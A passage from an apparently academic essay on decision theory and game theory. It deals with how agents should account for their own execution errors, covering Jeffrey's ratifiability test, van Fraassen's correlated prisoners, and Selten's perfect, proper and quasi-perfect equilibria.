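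Schwarz doubts that an agent can be certain even of a decision it makes now, with no time to fall asleep first. Although you surely know that you have decided to raise your arm, even if you don't know whether it will go up, this knowledge may not amount to certainty. You could be unsure exactly what you decided, or whether you really decided or only toyed with the idea. You could also be unsure beforehand whether you have the willpower to make the decision. None of your evidence seems to rule out these possibilities conclusively.

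He adds Richard Jeffrey's example of an expert marksman who adjusts his stance to the wind. The marksman is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. He may be nearly certain that he has decided to shoot at the target, but that description fits all of those choices equally well. He wouldn't recognise a description precise enough to pick out the one he made.

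An agent can also doubt that its choices come from its own reasons. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone who believes, perhaps correctly, that space aliens influence his choice in a random 1 per cent of the problems he faces. He can't tell beforehand which ones. The interference comes before the choice, so his act may match his choice and still not be what his beliefs and desires would have led him to do.

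Schwarz's own proposal starts with a robot whose decision module sends a command that normally moves it to the left. Given that command, the robot might assign probability 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying where it is, and it changes these numbers when it learns that the floor is slippery. Schwarz suggests that people also choose among inner control states, and that a model of an agent should represent each state by a bare label. When the agent chooses the label X, it becomes certain of X. But X doesn't describe anything in the world, and the agent still assigns a probability, given X, to its arm going up. Schwarz sets aside cases in which something interferes with the choosing itself, such as a demon who strikes you down just as you are about to decide to turn left.

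This makes certainty about one's choice safe by giving it almost no content. "I have decided to follow this policy" is an ordinary claim about oneself, and on Schwarz's view an agent could be wrong about it. Thinking of its options as decisions gives an agent a clear place to put its error rate, between the decision and the act, but doesn't give it any fact about itself that it may be sure of.

### Ratifiable choices

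Jeffrey proposed a decision rule that depends on the difference between choosing an act and performing it. His theory ranks acts by their evidential expected value, so it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a psychological twin in the prisoner's dilemma. He came to think both answers were wrong, but wanted to correct them without using any notion of cause. The rule, which he proposed in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, is that agents should make *ratifiable* choices. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes his motto for it: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

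To test a choice of A, the agent supposes that it has finally chosen A and updates its credences on that supposition. Using the updated credences, it works out the evidential value of performing A. It then works out the value of performing B instead, still supposing that it chose A. If A* stands for the final choice of A, then A is ratifiable when

V(A | A*) ≥ V(B | A*)

for every alternative B. The agent then tests a choice of B in the same way.

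In the cases Jeffrey has in mind, an agent finally chooses A but performs B because something intervenes between the choice and the act, such as a cerebral haemorrhage or a secret dose of truth serum. He rules out changes of mind, so these cases involve only execution errors.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right about the agent's final choice 99 per cent of the time, and that slips have nothing to do with what is in the opaque box.

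| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Final choice: one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Final choice: both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If the agent has chosen one box, the million is probably there, but the agent would get $1,000 more if its hand slipped and it took both. So choosing one box isn't ratifiable. If the agent has chosen both, the million is probably missing, but taking both still gets it $1,000 more than taking one, so only choosing both is ratifiable.

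The $991,000 in the table depends on the probability that the million is there, given that the agent chose one box and took both. Let e be the chance of that slip. By the ratio formula, the probability is

(P(chooses one) × 0.99 × e) / (P(chooses one) × e) = 0.99.

The e cancels, so the result is the same whether the agent slips once in a hundred times or once in a billion. But if e is exactly zero, the fraction is 0/0 and the table entry that should be $991,000 is undefined, so an agent that is certain of performing whatever it chooses can't carry out Jeffrey's test.

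Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability in a way that doesn't need slips. The agent first lists the states that its act cannot influence, in this case whether the million is in the box. It finds how likely each state K is on the supposition that it does A, and uses those same probabilities to evaluate B:

U(B | A) = the sum, over the states K, of P(K | A) × V(B and K).

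If the agent supposes that it will take one box, the value of taking both is then 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, which is again $991,000. This calculation doesn't require dividing by the probability of a slip. But the agent has to know which things its act can't influence, which is the causal knowledge Jeffrey was trying to do without. Jeffrey's version uses the chance of a slip in place of that knowledge. For this to work, the slip must give no evidence about the world beyond what the choice already gave. Skyrms notes that when the chosen act has a probability below 1, a misleading correlation can easily remain.

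### Two prisoners who slip together

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which the correlation remains, and Jeffrey reported it in the same 1983 edition. Two prisoners think so much alike that each expects the other to make the same choice. If both confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does, and Jeffrey wanted his rule to recommend it. Van Fraassen adds that whatever might stop one prisoner from acting on his choice is likely to affect the other in the same way, though neither man's slip causes the other's.

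Suppose the prisoners always make the same choice and each slips 1 per cent of the time. If their slips are independent, one man's slip is no evidence about whether the other slips. In the correlated case, each man slips with probability 0.95 when the other does. The overall slip rate is still 1 per cent, so one man almost never slips when the other doesn't. The expected years in prison are as follows.

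| Final choice | Act performed | Independent slips | Correlated slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Silence | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Silence | Confession | 0.04 | 3.80 |
| Confession | Confession | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Confession | Silence | 9.91 | 1.45 |

If the slips are independent, the rule works as Jeffrey intended. A prisoner who has chosen silence would do better to confess by accident, so silence isn't ratifiable, and confessing is. If the slips are correlated, a prisoner who has chosen silence but finds himself confessing should conclude that the other man is probably confessing too, which is bad news. A prisoner who has chosen to confess but finds himself silent should conclude that the other man is probably silent too, which is good news. So silence is now the only ratifiable choice. When a prisoner supposes that his choice is final, this removes the evidential link between the two men's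 choices, but the correlation between their slips creates a new link.

Which choices are ratifiable depends on how strongly the prisoners' slips are correlated. Let r be the probability that the other man slips, given that this one does. With these prison sentences, only confessing is ratifiable when r is below about 0.27, both choices are ratifiable when r is between about 0.27 and 0.67, and only silence is ratifiable when r is higher. Making the prisoners more reliable hardly changes the thresholds, which are about 0.25 and 0.67 if they slip once in a million times instead of once in a hundred. An agent can therefore be arbitrarily close to perfect execution and still get the wrong answer, because the test depends on how likely the other man is to slip if this one does, however unlikely a slip is.

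Sobel finds van Fraassen's story implausible. It would be strange if a haemorrhage or a dose of truth serum affected one prisoner if and only if it affected the other, and the influence can't work by changing anyone's mind, because that wouldn't count as a slip. He still accepts that the case is possible and that this is enough to refute the rule. A partial version seems less far-fetched. If a guard puts truth serum in the tea urn, both men may confess after choosing silence, though nothing comparable would make both stay silent after choosing to confess. With the numbers above, both choices would then be ratifiable, and the rule couldn't be used to choose between them.

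Sobel thinks a different case is more decisive. You are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure it has sold out. You also believe that the cinema flashes a subliminal message on the screen when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that you will go to the lobby only if the message influences you. It is sensible to stay in your seat. But suppose your final choice is to stay. If you then found yourself walking to the lobby anyway, the most likely explanation would be the message, so there would probably be popcorn. Going then looks better than staying, so staying isn't ratifiable. If your final choice is instead to go, you expect there to be popcorn. A failure to go would probably have some unrelated cause, such as being hit by a truck, so it wouldn't change your mind about the popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable, even though you are nearly sure the popcorn has sold out.

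Ordinary slips often provide this kind of evidence. James Reason put cat food in the teapot because his cat was howling, so someone who knew only about the slip would have had good reason to think there was a hungry cat nearby. Slips that depend on the agent's surroundings are evidence about those surroundings, and treating them as uninformative requires an extra assumption.

### Can the rule be repaired?

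Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory differently, arguing that whatever makes the two prisoners alike can affect a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the other prisoner from its choice, so it should confess under evidential theory too. Armendt replies that slips don't come from the agent's beliefs and desires, so knowing them doesn't remove the link between one prisoner's slip and the other's.

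To block this, Eells and Elliott Sober required a rational agent to believe that its slips are symmetric. Given that the other prisoner confesses, the agent must consider two slips equally likely: choosing silence but confessing by accident, and choosing to confess but staying silent by accident. In the correlated example, if each choice has probability one half, the probability that the other prisoner confesses and the agent makes the first slip is 0.00475, compared with 0.00025 for the second. The first is 19 times as likely, so the condition fails.

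Eells and Sober argue that an agent whose slips aren't symmetric shouldn't see itself as facing a real decision, because it believes its act will match the correlation however it deliberates. Armendt answers that only an extreme asymmetry would have that effect. The prisoners in the example do what they chose 99 per cent of the time, so deliberating has a point, but evidential theory still recommends silence. Eells and Sober also suggest that the standards of rational choice apply less fully the more asymmetric the slips are. Armendt doubts this, and adds that even if it were true, evidential theory would still fail in cases where those standards apply to a considerable degree. His answer seems right, since people with imperfect control over their acts make decisions all the time.

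Huttegger has more recently built models in which evidential deliberation ends with the agent taking both boxes. He holds that evidential and causal decision theory conflict only when a decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent. A prisoner whose slips are correlated with the other prisoner's is in that position. If the slips are independent, the two theories agree even when the agent expects to slip.

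Armendt thinks causal decision theory was right all along and doesn't need a test of ratifiability. This view holds up even if we treat the prisoners' options as choices that they may fail to carry out. When a prisoner doesn't slip, choosing to confess shortens his sentence by at least one year compared with choosing silence. When he does slip, it lengthens his sentence by at most six years, because he then stays silent when the other choice would have led him to confess. At a slip rate of 1 per cent, choosing to confess shortens his expected sentence by at least 0.99 − 0.06 = 0.93 years, no matter how his slips are correlated with the other man's.

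Joyce's *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* (2007) defends ratifiability, but in a way that Jeffrey wanted to avoid. Joyce argues that Jeffrey's worries about the rule weren't compelling, and that the ratifiability arguments that work assume causal decision theory. The prisoners' case shows how an argument can depend on that assumption. Suppose that one prisoner has finally chosen silence and assumes that his act can't affect the other man. His credence that the other man stays silent is then 0.99 whether he himself stays silent or confesses, because he doesn't treat his own slip as evidence about the other man. His expected sentence is 1.09 years if he stays silent and 0.04 if he confesses, exactly as with independent slips, so silence is no longer ratifiable. But his only reason for ignoring the evidence in his slip is that the slip doesn't cause anything the other man does.

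Jeffrey himself gave up on the rule, saying in *Decision*, a later book chapter, that it broke down in certain cases. He also holds that choosing an option only brings its probability near 1, because the agent may bungle the attempt or revise the decision. By then he doubted that Newcomb's problem was a decision problem at all, since the story gives the agent too much information about its own act. Suppose the act and the prediction match with probability 0.99 whichever act the agent performs, and also whichever prediction the predictor makes. The laws of probability then require the agent to give each act a probability of exactly one half. While those figures stay fixed, the agent can't become more confident of one act than of the other, which is what people do when they make up their minds.

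Joyce replies that an agent's beliefs about the acts immediately open to it are closely tied to what causes those acts. By making up its mind, the agent creates new evidence about what it will do, and this evidence can outweigh any correlation it already knew about. The agent doesn't have to hold all the figures fixed, so Newcomb's problem is a real decision. This is a good reply about choosing, because becoming convinced that you are choosing both boxes can help bring that choice about, but it doesn't extend to slips, because becoming convinced that your hand won't slip doesn't make it steadier.

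## How does game theory build small mistakes into its players?

Jeffrey's test of ratifiability requires some chance of a slip, because an agent that is certain it will do what it chooses can't work out what the alternatives would be worth. Eight years earlier, game theorists had also added small errors to deal with a similar problem, which involved moves that no one expects a player to make.

In game theory, a *strategy* is a policy that covers even positions that the player's own earlier moves rule out. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. A bad choice in a position that the players never reach doesn't lower anyone's payoff, so it can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) set out to exclude equilibria that contain such choices.

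Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give a simple example. The first player can end the game, which gives her 2 and the second player 5, or let him move. If he moves, Left gives her 4 and him 1, while Right gives them both 0. Suppose she ends the game and his strategy is to choose Right. This is a Nash equilibrium, because she prefers 2 to 0 and he never has to carry out his strategy. But if he did get to move, he would do better to choose Left. Once she realises this, she should let him move, because she will get 4 instead of 2.

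In 1965, Selten first tried to solve this by requiring an equilibrium in every *subgame*, meaning every part of the game that could be played by itself. This rules out Right, but Selten later found a three-player game where this requirement isn't enough. The first player gives the move to either the second player or the third. If the second player gets the move, they can end the game with 1 for everyone or pass the move to the third, who chooses Up or Down without knowing which player passed it. If the first player passed it, Down gives the three players 3, 2 and 2, and Up gives them nothing. If the second player passed it, Down gives them 4, 4 and 0, and Up gives them 0, 0 and 1.

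In one equilibrium, the first player gives the move directly to the third, who chooses Down, while the second player's strategy is to end the game if he ever gets to move. Ending it would give him 1 point, while letting it continue would give him 4. The subgame rule can't exclude this equilibrium, because the third player can't tell the two routes apart, so the second player's move doesn't begin a separate game. But if the first player sometimes gives the second player the move by mistake, the second player gets about 3 points less each time than he would by letting the game continue.

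### The perturbed game

A *perturbed game* is a copy of a game in which the players must make every available move with at least some small probability. A *perfect equilibrium* is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium if the players remember what they knew and did earlier.

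A game with one move each is enough to show how the test works. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both Up-Left and Down-Right are Nash equilibria. To test Down-Right, suppose the column player intends Right but slips to Left with probability e. The row player's expected payoffs are

Up: 1 × e + 2 × (1 − e) = 2 − e

Down: 0 × e + 2 × (1 − e) = 2 − 2e.

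Up is better than Down by e. The two are equal only if e is zero, so Down-Right fails the test for every positive e. The game is symmetric, so the column player has the same reason to switch to Left. Up-Left passes the test because, if the column player intends Left and slips to Right with probability e, Up is worth 1 + e and Down only 2e.

So Selten's test selects the equilibrium in which both players get 1 and rejects the one in which both get 2. Down is *weakly dominated* by Up, meaning it is never better and sometimes worse. The two moves are equally good if the column player is certain to choose Right, but any doubt about that makes Up better.

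The result depends on a tie. If Down-Right paid each player 2.01, Down would be the better reply to Right whenever e was below 1/101, and Down-Right would be a perfect equilibrium. Yet players who slipped 2 per cent of the time would do better to abandon it, because Up would be worth 1.98 and Down about 1.97. A perfect equilibrium therefore may not be a good guide for players with a known error rate, since the definition only concerns what happens as that rate goes to zero.

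### Costly mistakes and cheap ones

An equilibrium counts as perfect if it survives some pattern of slips, and the pattern can be a strange one. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, use this game as an illustration:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

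Suppose the column player intends to play Centre. Middle and Bottom both give the row player 2 unless the column player slips. If he slips to Left, Middle is better by 1, and if he slips to Right, Bottom is better by 1. Middle-Centre is a perfect equilibrium because it still holds if slips to Left are more common than slips to Right.

But against Middle, the column player loses a whole point by slipping to Left and almost nothing by slipping to Right. Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978) introduced *proper equilibrium*, in which worse mistakes are much rarer. If one strategy is worse for a player than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's, where ε is a small number that goes to zero. Slips to Right must then be far more common than slips to Left, so the row player switches to Bottom, and only Bottom-Right is proper.

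Myerson's condition makes sense for players who take more care when more is at stake, but it isn't obviously true of random slips. The physician who wrote 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 made an error that was easy to make and potentially very harmful.

### A wrong move or a wrong plan

In a game with several moves, players can have a small chance of adopting the wrong strategy for the whole game, or a small, independent chance of error at each move. Selten chose the second approach. He argued that the *normal form*, a table of whole strategies, is inadequate because it doesn't show which equilibria are subgame perfect. He replaced it with an "agent normal form", which treats each of a player's decisions as if a separate agent made it. This also fits the idea of a trembling hand, since a slip usually produces one wrong move rather than a new plan for the rest of the game.

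*Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) shows how much the choice matters, using a game from a 1992 paper by Reny. The first player can stop, which gives each player 2, or continue. If she continues, the second player can stop, which gives each player 1, or continue. If the second player also continues, the first player can stop, which gives each player 0, or finish, which gives each player 3.

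Suppose she intends to stop at her first move but continues by mistake. If she has an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each move, the second player should expect her to finish at her next move with probability 0.99. Continuing is worth 2.97 to him and stopping is worth 1, so he continues. Knowing this, she should have continued on purpose, so allowing for mistakes rules out an equilibrium in which she stops at once.

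Now suppose that her errors are wrong plans. One time in 100 she follows the plan "continue, then stop", and one time in 10,000 she follows "continue, then finish". If the second player sees her continue, the odds are 100 to 1 that she will stop at her second move. Continuing is worth only about 0.03 to him, so he stops, and she is right to stop at her first move and take 2. If the two wrong plans were equally likely, continuing would be worth 1.5 to him and the equilibrium would fail again. So adding mistaken plans doesn't settle how to play the game until we know which mistakes are more common.

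The execution errors discussed so far are wrong moves, as in Selten's model. An agent might instead pick up the wrong plan and follow it faithfully. Its later acts are then wrong as a group, so the first wrong act is evidence about the rest. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that Selten's model can allow weakly dominated strategies in games with several moves, whereas a model with mistakes over whole strategies would rule them out. Some players use such strategies to guard against their own later slips.

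### What to believe after a surprising move

If the second player in Reny's game is certain that the first will stop but she continues, he can't use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to revise his beliefs, because it gives 0/0. Milchtaich notes that the rule can't determine beliefs about an event that should not have happened if the players had kept to their equilibrium strategies.

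Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made such beliefs part of the solution. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and, at every point where someone might have to move, beliefs about how the game has gone so far. Each player's choices must be best given these beliefs, even at points the players don't expect to reach. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, meaning they are the limit of beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule from strategies in which every move has a positive probability.

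For example, suppose a player has three moves and intends the first. Her opponent sees only that she did something else. If she slips to the second move with probability e and to the third with probability 3e, he should give the second move probability e/(e + 3e), or 1/4. The e cancels, as it did in Jeffrey's test, so he can keep this belief even when e has gone to zero. If she slips to the third move with probability e² instead, his probability for the second is e/(e + e²), which approaches 1 as e goes to zero, so beliefs of 1/4 and 1 are both consistent.

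In a sequential equilibrium, the slips affect only the players' beliefs. A perfect equilibrium also requires players to choose well against the slips themselves. Down-Right in the two-by-two game is therefore sequential but not perfect. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain, Kreps and Wilson showed that the same strategies satisfy both definitions for almost all payoffs. For example, Down-Right becomes perfect if we raise its payoffs from 2 to 2.01, and it stops being a Nash equilibrium if we lower them to 1.99.

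Kreps and Wilson also claimed that consistent beliefs had a more basic justification. Kreps and Ramey (1987) examined this claim in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* and, according to Hillas and Kohlberg, found a fatal flaw in it. Kreps and Ramey also questioned whether a player who has just seen a surprising move should still expect everyone to follow the equilibrium.

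In Reny's game, the second player has just seen the first do something that the equilibrium ruled out. Reny thought that the second player therefore needn't assume that she will choose sensibly at her next move. He proposed a weaker version of sequential equilibrium that drops this assumption about players who have already departed from their strategies. Dilmé proves that this version allows exactly the outcomes that can arise when there is a small chance that a player was irrational from the start and payoffs may also differ slightly from those stated. It allows the first player in Reny's game to stop immediately for a payoff of 2.

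Game theorists can exclude far fewer equilibria if surprising moves can be signs of irrationality. Hillas and Kohlberg describe two results of this kind. Reny showed, as did Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, that if a surprising move can mean that the player who made it is irrational, or has different payoffs from the ones in the game, then every equilibrium that survives mistakes over whole strategies is self-enforcing. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine also showed that if the move can mean that the *other* players' payoffs are different, then every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing. The second result would bring back the equilibrium in the first example, where the second player would choose Right and get nothing.

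Hillas and Kohlberg resist this conclusion. They think that players who are sure enough of each other's rationality would give up that belief only if they saw compelling evidence against it. A surprising move may also be deliberate. By continuing in Reny's game, the first player gives up a guaranteed payoff of 2, which makes sense only if she is aiming for 3. Her opponent could therefore take her move as a sign that she means to finish. Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*.

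If we leave deliberate surprises aside, the second player can choose between the other two explanations by how common each is. He should continue if he thinks she is more than one-third likely to finish. Suppose that one player in 100 slips at the first move, and that one in 10,000 is confused and will stop at the end. A surprising move is then a slip 99 per cent of the time, and he should continue. If the two rates are reversed, he should stop. His choice depends on the ratio between the rates, so if the first player practises until she hardly ever slips but is just as likely as before to be confused, her surprising moves become stronger evidence of confusion.

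### Are the mistakes real?

Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish two ways to understand these small errors. On one reading, players really do make mistakes, and we can't think coherently about a game in which mistakes are impossible. Hillas and Kohlberg quote Robert Aumann's remark that true rationality "requires 'noise'". On the other reading, the errors represent a player's slight doubt about what the *others* will do, though she has no doubt about her own acts or plans. This is one way to understand quasi-perfect equilibrium, a later variant of Selten's idea.

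Hillas and Kohlberg reject the claim that games without mistakes make no sense. They think a theory of such games would be more general, because anyone who believes in mistakes can write them into the rules. If a player slips 2 per cent of the time, for example, we can add a random event that replaces her chosen move 2 per cent of the time. This is a better way to treat known execution errors than letting them shrink to zero. In the 2.01 version of the two-by-two game, it correctly shows that a 2 per cent error rate makes Down-Right a bad choice, even though Down-Right is a perfect equilibrium.

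The second reading is closer to the idea that an agent may be certain of its own performance, but it only assumes that certainty. A player can be unsure about her opponents and also be prone to slips herself. The mathematics doesn't require her to ignore her own slips, so doing so needs a separate justification.

### Probability 1 with a second theory in reserve

In a companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) showed how an agent can give an event probability 1 and still have definite views about what follows if it doesn't happen. They replaced the agent's single set of probabilities with an ordered list of sets. The first is the agent's primary theory, the second is its secondary theory, and so on. To compare two options, the agent works out their expected values under the primary theory and uses the secondary theory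 only if they tie. They called this a *lexicographic* probability system because dictionaries order words the same way, with later letters mattering only when the earlier ones match.

Suppose someone is betting on a die. In her primary theory, it lands on each face with probability 1/6. In her secondary theory, it comes to rest on one of its twelve edges. One bet pays $1 if the die lands on face 2 or on any edge, and another pays some amount v if it lands on face 1. If v is even slightly more than $1, she prefers the second bet, because it has the higher expected payoff under her primary theory and she uses the secondary theory only to break ties. If v is exactly $1, the bets tie under the primary theory and she prefers the first because it also pays on an edge, so no value of v makes her indifferent.

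This also gives her conditional probabilities. If she learns that the die has landed on an edge, she discards the primary theory, which gave that event probability zero, and uses the secondary theory, in which each edge has probability 1/12.

In the two-by-two game, the row player's primary theory is that her opponent chooses Right, so Up and Down tie at 2. Her secondary theory is that he chooses Left, which makes Up worth 1 and Down worth 0, so she chooses Up. She gets the same answer as with small slips, but without giving e a value. Blume and colleagues proved that sequences of shrinking slips and lexicographic beliefs are interchangeable in finite games, and used this result to restate perfect and proper equilibrium. In *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption*, Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016) call such beliefs a relatively standard tool.

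With three or more players, the restatement has to assume that each player's errors are independent of the others'. Blume and colleagues call this requirement stringent and "perhaps not totally compelling". Van Fraassen's two prisoners, whose slips were correlated, would violate it.

The same preferences can also come from a single set of probabilities that includes *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Blume and colleagues were concerned with uncertainty about the world and about other players, but their method can also describe an agent's beliefs about its own slips. Suppose James Reason gives an infinitesimal probability ε to spooning cat food into the teapot, and 0.8ε to doing so and noticing immediately. The ratio formula works again and gives 0.8ε/ε = 0.8 as his probability of noticing, given the slip. His credence in making the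 tea correctly is 1 − ε in this notation but exactly 1 in his primary theory if he uses a lexicographic list, so whether he counts as certain depends partly on which notation we choose.

If each step of a policy has an infinitesimal error probability ε, the probability of at least one error in a thousand steps is at most 1,000ε, which is still infinitesimal. Ordinary error probabilities, by contrast, can add up to a large chance of error over a long policy.

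But an agent with an ordinary error rate can't make that rate infinitesimal by changing the notation. Suppose a slip at the next step would cost $1,000,000, and a one-cent device would prevent it. An agent whose primary theory rules out the slip won't buy the device, because under that theory the cent is wasted. If its real chance of slipping is one in a thousand, the device would have saved it $1,000 on average.

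## Should a player allow for her own future mistakes?

A player who has several moves to make may slip at a later one, and the risk of this can affect which first move is best. Selten's perfect equilibrium requires her to allow for such slips. In 1984 the game theorist Eric van Damme proposed a variant, *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, in which she allows for slips by the other players but assumes she won't make any more herself.

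Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, sets out both definitions. Let b stand for the strategies the players intend to follow, and let b′ stand for the same strategies with a small chance of every unintended move. At each point where a player might have to move, her intended move must be best on these assumptions about the rest of the game:

| | Her own other moves | Everyone else's moves |
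|---|---|---|
| Perfect equilibrium | b′ (with slips) | b′ (with slips) |
| Quasi-perfect equilibrium | b (no slips) | b′ (with slips) |

The condition must hold for a whole sequence of b′s in which the chance of a slip shrinks to zero.

A quasi-perfect strategy still has to include good moves for positions that the player could reach only through her own errors. But once she is in such a position, she again assumes that she will make no more errors. Even if she has made an error on each of her last five moves, she is certain that she will carry out the sixth as planned. If her errors cluster, though, those five are strong evidence that she will make another.

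### Two small games

Blume and Meier use two small games to argue that each definition can give the wrong answer. In the first, a player can make a decision herself or hand it to a second player. Whoever decides can choose an outcome that gives both players 1 or an outcome that gives both 0. If she slips with probability e1 when she decides, and he slips with probability e2, then

keeping the decision is worth 1 − e1

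handing it over is worth 1 − e2.

She should hand the decision to him if her chance of slipping, e1, is larger than his, e2. A perfect equilibrium only has to hold for one pattern of slip probabilities that shrink to zero, so we can choose a pattern in which she is always twice as likely to slip as he is. She then does better by handing over the decision, so doing so is part of a perfect equilibrium.

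Blume and Meier object that handing over the decision is weakly dominated. It gives her 1 only if he chooses well, whereas keeping the decision and choosing well gives her 1 whatever he would have done. In quasi-perfect equilibrium she keeps the decision, as they want, because she ignores her own error probability e1 and compares 1 with 1 − e2.

But their objection assumes that she will follow each plan exactly. "Keep the decision and choose well" is certain to give her 1 only if she is certain to choose well. If she makes a mistake 2 per cent of the time and he makes one 0.1 per cent of the time, she does better to let him decide.

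The second game has only one player. She can take 1 immediately, or she can pass it up and move again. At the second move she gets 1 if she does what she intends and 0 if she slips. In a perfect equilibrium she takes the 1 immediately, because waiting is worth only 1 − e. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium she ignores e, so the options tie and she may pass up the sure 1. Van Damme had used this example himself, but Blume and Meier find the play odd. They argue that if mistakes are possible, she has no reason to risk one later when she can have her best payoff now. This objection is stronger than their first, because waiting gains her nothing even if she is almost certain that she won't slip.

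Weak dominance is the problem in both games, but it appears in the first when we compare whole plans and in the second when we treat each of a player's moves as made by a separate person, as Selten did. In the first game, handing over the decision is dominated as a plan. It isn't dominated if a separate person makes each move, because the person who makes her later move might choose badly too. In the second game, the plan of waiting and then taking 1 ties with taking 1 immediately. But if a separate person makes the second move, waiting is never better for the first person and is sometimes worse.

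### A vote on who decides

In the first game, the player does keep the decision in some perfect equilibria, since we could instead choose a pattern of errors in which the other player makes mistakes more often. *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens 1995) describes a game in which each player has a single dominant strategy, but the equilibrium in which both use it isn't perfect, so no perfect equilibrium gives the undominated answer.

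In Hillas and Kohlberg's example, two players agree on what decision should be made but have to vote on which of them makes it. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the decision they agree on is made automatically. If each votes for himself or herself, a fair coin toss determines who decides. The person who decides isn't told whether the votes or the coin toss selected them.

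Suppose that the good decision is worth 1 to each player and the bad one is worth 0. The first player decides wrongly by accident with probability e1, and the second with probability e2. Ignoring slips in the voting itself, the first player's expected payoffs are:

| | He votes for himself | He votes for her |
|---|---|---|
| She votes for herself | 1 − (e1 + e2)/2 | 1 − e1 |
| She votes for him | 1 − e2 | 1 |

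If he votes for himself, she gains (e1 − e2)/2 by voting for him, so she should do it if she is more likely to err than he is. If he votes for her, she gains e1 by voting for him, so she should always do it. The same reasoning applies to him, with e1 and e2 exchanged.

Both players can vote for themselves only if they are equally likely to err, so e1 must equal e2. Even then, players can also slip when voting. If e1 and e2 are both e, and he votes for her by accident with probability d, she gains d × e by voting for him. So for any pattern of slips, at least one player does better to vote for the other, and no perfect equilibrium has both players voting for themselves.

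Yet if you can count on following your strategy, the only admissible one is to vote for yourself and decide correctly. If the other player votes for you, you get 1 either way. If he votes for himself, you have a 50% chance of making the decision and preventing him from making an error.

For players who do make mistakes, though, the perfect equilibrium seems better. Suppose e1 is 0.02 and e2 is 0.01. If both vote for themselves, each has an expected payoff of 0.985. If each votes for the other, the good decision happens automatically and both get 1. She has reason to vote for him because she is more likely to err. He then has reason to vote for her, unless she is so much more error-prone that he has to worry about her voting for herself by accident.

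### The case for ignoring your own slips

Mertens concluded that quasi-perfect equilibrium may be the better concept. Blume and Meier quote his complaint about a common belief that perfect equilibria avoid dominated strategies. Harsanyi and Selten had repeated the claim in a book and credited it to Kohlberg and Mertens himself. Mertens wrote that all four should have known better, and that he couldn't believe it when he saw the claim in print.

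Quasi-perfect equilibria never use weakly dominated strategies for the whole game, and like sequential equilibria they require sensible choices even after surprising moves. Mertens wrote that the "quasi" concept "seems in fact far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". His view has been influential. Farina's lecture notes, *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (2021), report that game theorists now consider quasi-perfection better than the original concept, and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) builds quasi-perfection into an axiom about reasoning backwards from the end of a game.

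In the voting game, a player who ignores her own mistakes sets e1 to zero and keeps e2 above zero. If the other player votes for himself, she then expects to lose e2/2 by voting for him, so she votes for herself. He reasons the same way and votes for himself. Each acts as if the other were more likely to err, so at least one of them is wrong.

This is a serious problem if the errors are real slips, but less so if they represent doubt about what the other player intends. Two people who haven't spoken can each reasonably be surer of their own intentions than of the other's. Quasi-perfect equilibrium therefore makes most sense for an agent that is certain of what it will choose, though that doesn't justify certainty that it will carry out its choices without error.

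Perfect equilibrium also makes the strong assumption that both voters work from the same perturbed game, and so agree about which of them is more likely to err. Strangers might not know which of them is more error-prone, and if each thought the other was, both could sensibly vote for themselves.

Ignoring later slips also makes sense if a player errs by adopting the wrong plan rather than by making the wrong move. Suppose she has a 1 per cent chance of adopting the wrong plan, whichever plan she intends, but then follows the adopted plan without error. In Blume and Meier's first game, keeping the decision gives her no extra opportunity to err, so she has no reason to hand it over.

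In Myerson's proper equilibrium, players sometimes adopt wrong plans but adopt worse ones much more rarely. Van Damme proved that every proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect in any game tree with the same table of strategies and payoffs. Hillas showed that the reverse is false by finding an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every such tree but not proper. He also proved that an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every such tree is proper if the same sequence of shrinking mistakes supports it in all of them.

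### Possible, but infinitely less likely

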